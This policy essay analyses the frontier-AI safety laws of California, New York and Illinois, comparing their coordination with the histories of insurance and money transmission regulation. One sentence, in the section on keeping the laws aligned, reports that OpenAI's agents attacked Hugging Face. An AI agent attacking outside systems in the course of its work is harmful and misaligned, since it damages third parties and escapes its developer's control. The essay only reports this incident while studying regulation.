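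Revenue is harder to disguise. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a developer cannot put its models in a subsidiary and treat that subsidiary as a small firm, which is roughly what life insurers did with captives. But the test lags a company's growth because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not be a large developer until January 2028.

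A developer does not need to produce a transparency report for a model that only its employees use. The report is required when the developer "deploys" a model, which Illinois defines as making it available to a third party, other than mainly for research or evaluation. An internal model is still covered by the safety framework and the incident rules, and the state gets summaries of its risks, but the public does not see them. The public loses the same information whatever the developer's motive, but we have no good evidence that a developer has kept a model internal to avoid state law. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026 because it was good at finding software flaws, and releasing it to selected partners would normally count as deployment anyway.

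Audits under the Illinois law start in 2028, so no developer has yet had the chance to choose a lenient auditor. The statute bars financial ties and forbids making payment depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help anyone checking an auditor's work later. But a developer can switch auditors every year, and with so few large developers, losing one client could seriously hurt an auditor.

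The International Center for Law & Economics instead expects a shortage of qualified auditors to cause long waits and high prices. It was discussing an early New York bill, whose audit requirement legislators later dropped, but the concern applies to Illinois. A shortage would also make it easier for good auditors to be strict, because their clients would have few alternatives.

On this evidence, hemp is a better guide to arbitrage in frontier AI than captive insurance is. A developer gains little from choosing a state, but it could gain by exploiting exactly how the laws define "frontier model" or "deploy". Those definitions are nearly the same in every state, so uniform laws would not prevent this.

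Developers also have less need for arbitrage because each writes its own safety framework. The main dispute so far has been about whether a company kept its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI in February, alleged that OpenAI had again broken California's law. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, weak enforcement in California would have been enough to let OpenAI break its commitments, and a lenient state would have been no use to it.

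### Coordination without an NAIC

The states that regulate frontier AI seem to have no permanent association of regulators. The three offices also differ in kind, since New York put its office in a financial regulator while California and Illinois chose emergency agencies. New York's department does, however, have long experience with the NAIC and CSBS.

Legislators have done the coordinating instead. Governor Gavin Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS also found that key state lawmakers had coordinated and had heard from many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups.

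That small circle of experts does some of the work of an association. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others, offers guidance on applying California's law, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. One of its writers now works for California's frontier AI regulator and another for Anthropic. Such people can carry ideas between states quickly, but unlike the NAIC in accreditation, they can't inspect each department or give local companies a reason to care about the result.

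Sharing information will be an early test of coordination between states. Illinois lets its officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies", but does not expressly mention regulators in other states. A developer might tell California and Illinois different things about the same incident without either office noticing. Money transmission regulators built shared filing systems partly to avoid this kind of duplication. An agreement between three offices could fix the problem without a national association.

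Keeping the texts aligned will be harder as they change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, made the request in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If California agrees, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to follow. A Michigan bill, which CSIS says is not close to passing, would cover different companies because it defines them by spending on computing rather than by a count of operations. It would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Illinois has at least prevented a patchwork inside its own borders by barring its cities from regulating frontier models.

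R Street proposes a standing working group in the Commerce Department to help federal and state officials agree on definitions. This would be cheap, and states might welcome it. But the NAIC and CSBS belong to the states, and much of their drive has come from wanting to keep the federal government out. The White House told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, so a working group run by that department would have trouble winning the same loyalty from states.

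### Convergence in years, capabilities in months

State insurance and money transmission rules usually took years to converge, even with pressure from Congress. Insurance accreditation took about a decade to reach most states, and the reinsurance change and the current model law for money transmitters each took about five years to spread.

AI models change much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The tasks are mostly in software.

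At that rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audits, so a model released at the end of that period could complete tasks 32 times as long as one released at the beginning. Over the five years that the reinsurance change took, task length would double nearly 17 times, from one hour to about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work. This calculation shows that a five-year process would produce rules for models very different from those its drafters had seen, though it is not a forecast.

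Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while one kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, because a model that can work alone for a week may be safer than one that can work alone for a day if its developer controls it better.

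The frontier laws have so far converged faster than the historical ones. California, New York and Illinois arrived at similar texts in less than a year, though three willing states are much easier to align than fifty. They also agreed on a kind of rule that goes out of date fairly slowly. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish and follow a safety plan can remain useful through several generations of models if the developer keeps the plan current, but a fixed compute threshold such as 10^26 operations cannot. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule written for a few exceptional models could end up covering ordinary ones, even as smaller models gain abilities that were once exceptional.

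The slow repair of the hemp definition showed that federal law can take a long time to fix, though, so speed is not a clear argument for it. If one state's definition goes out of date, another state can adopt a better one and show that it works, while a federal ceiling would leave everyone waiting for Congress or an agency to act.

### Objections to the comparison

The three fields are a small, nonrandom sample. All three have kept state regulation for decades, so they leave out industries in which Congress took over early. They are therefore not evidence of how often patchworks last or how likely preemption is. They are better evidence of how particular effects come about, such as how one state's reserve rule came to protect customers in another. There is also variety within each field, and insurance alone faced four federal threats with different designs and results.

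A more serious objection is that the three histories did not involve catastrophic risk. When a money transmitter or an insurer fails, victims can usually recover at least part of what they lost, and regulators can learn from the failure. Insurance accreditation, for example, grew out of a wave of insolvencies. Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a state cannot responsibly wait for several catastrophes to learn which rule works. Regulators have to learn from near misses instead, and the state laws do not require developers to report all of them.

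This weakens the argument for letting states experiment, but it also changes the value of duplication. In the invented example, the separate demands of three states cost a developer $600,000 a year, or $3 million for five such developers. That would be worth paying if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. A second regulator might do that by noticing something the first one missed. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a warning sign, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 9 percent of the time. But their mistakes would be closely related, because they would be reading the same developer's account of the same model. Sending the same report to three states would therefore add little safety, while an Illinois audit that California does not require could add much more.

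National security gives the federal government a role it mostly lacked in the older fields. Federal officials cared about money laundering and drug treaties, but they did not have to decide whether a payments app was too dangerous for foreigners to use. In June 2026 the government made that kind of decision about Anthropic's models without a new law from Congress. The voluntary federal testing program allows up to 30 days of vetting before a release, and CSIS reports that the federal testing center has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. No state emergency office could match the center's access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs.

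The federal government can lead on security without removing state transparency rules. A conflict could arise over incident reports, because Illinois's redaction clause covers published documents but does not mention these reports. A federal order could forbid a developer from disclosing an incident that Illinois requires it to report within 72 hours. The order would prevail if it had a sound basis in federal law. Congress could write a narrow rule for such cases without displacing other state rules.

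### Whether friction between governments helps

Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* is the strongest academic defense of a role for the states. It describes three forms AI federalism could take. Under federalism "by default", Congress does little, states fill the gaps and courts settle the disputes. Under federalism "by design", Congress decides what each level of government does, either by blocking some state rules or by setting up programs that both levels run. "Dynamic" federalism mixes the two, with federal and state officials sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. Rubenstein expects federalism by default for the foreseeable future but prefers the dynamic form.

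Money transmission has mostly been federalism by default, and the GENIUS Act is a clear case of federalism by design. Insurance is closest to the dynamic form, and its record supports Rubenstein's claim that too little friction "can be as dangerous as too much". State regulators improved when Congress threatened them, and Congress never had to create a federal solvency agency. But friction was expensive for people outside the contest between Congress and the states, such as insurance agents who needed a license from each state.

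R Street and the International Center for Law & Economics see friction mainly as waste. R Street says Congress should act before California sets the rules for everyone, an outcome it calls "the Sacramento effect". It also warns that slower growth in American AI would help China. It would leave consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws to the states, and accepts that Congress could address frontier safety in the same bill. The center favored a moratorium while policymakers designed a national framework. Both wrote mainly about broad rules for businesses that use AI, and those businesses could reasonably fear costs like those of the payments start-up in the cost example.

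For frontier developers, the evidence currently favors Rubenstein, because the friction is low and the federal government has not passed a safety law that could replace the states' rules. But his case applies less well to catastrophic risk. He values federalism because Americans disagree about what AI policy should aim for, as they do with hiring software or political deepfakes. They disagree much less about whether a model should help someone build a biological weapon. On catastrophic risk, the value of having several governments depends less on respecting different preferences than on whether one of them will catch a mistake the others have made.
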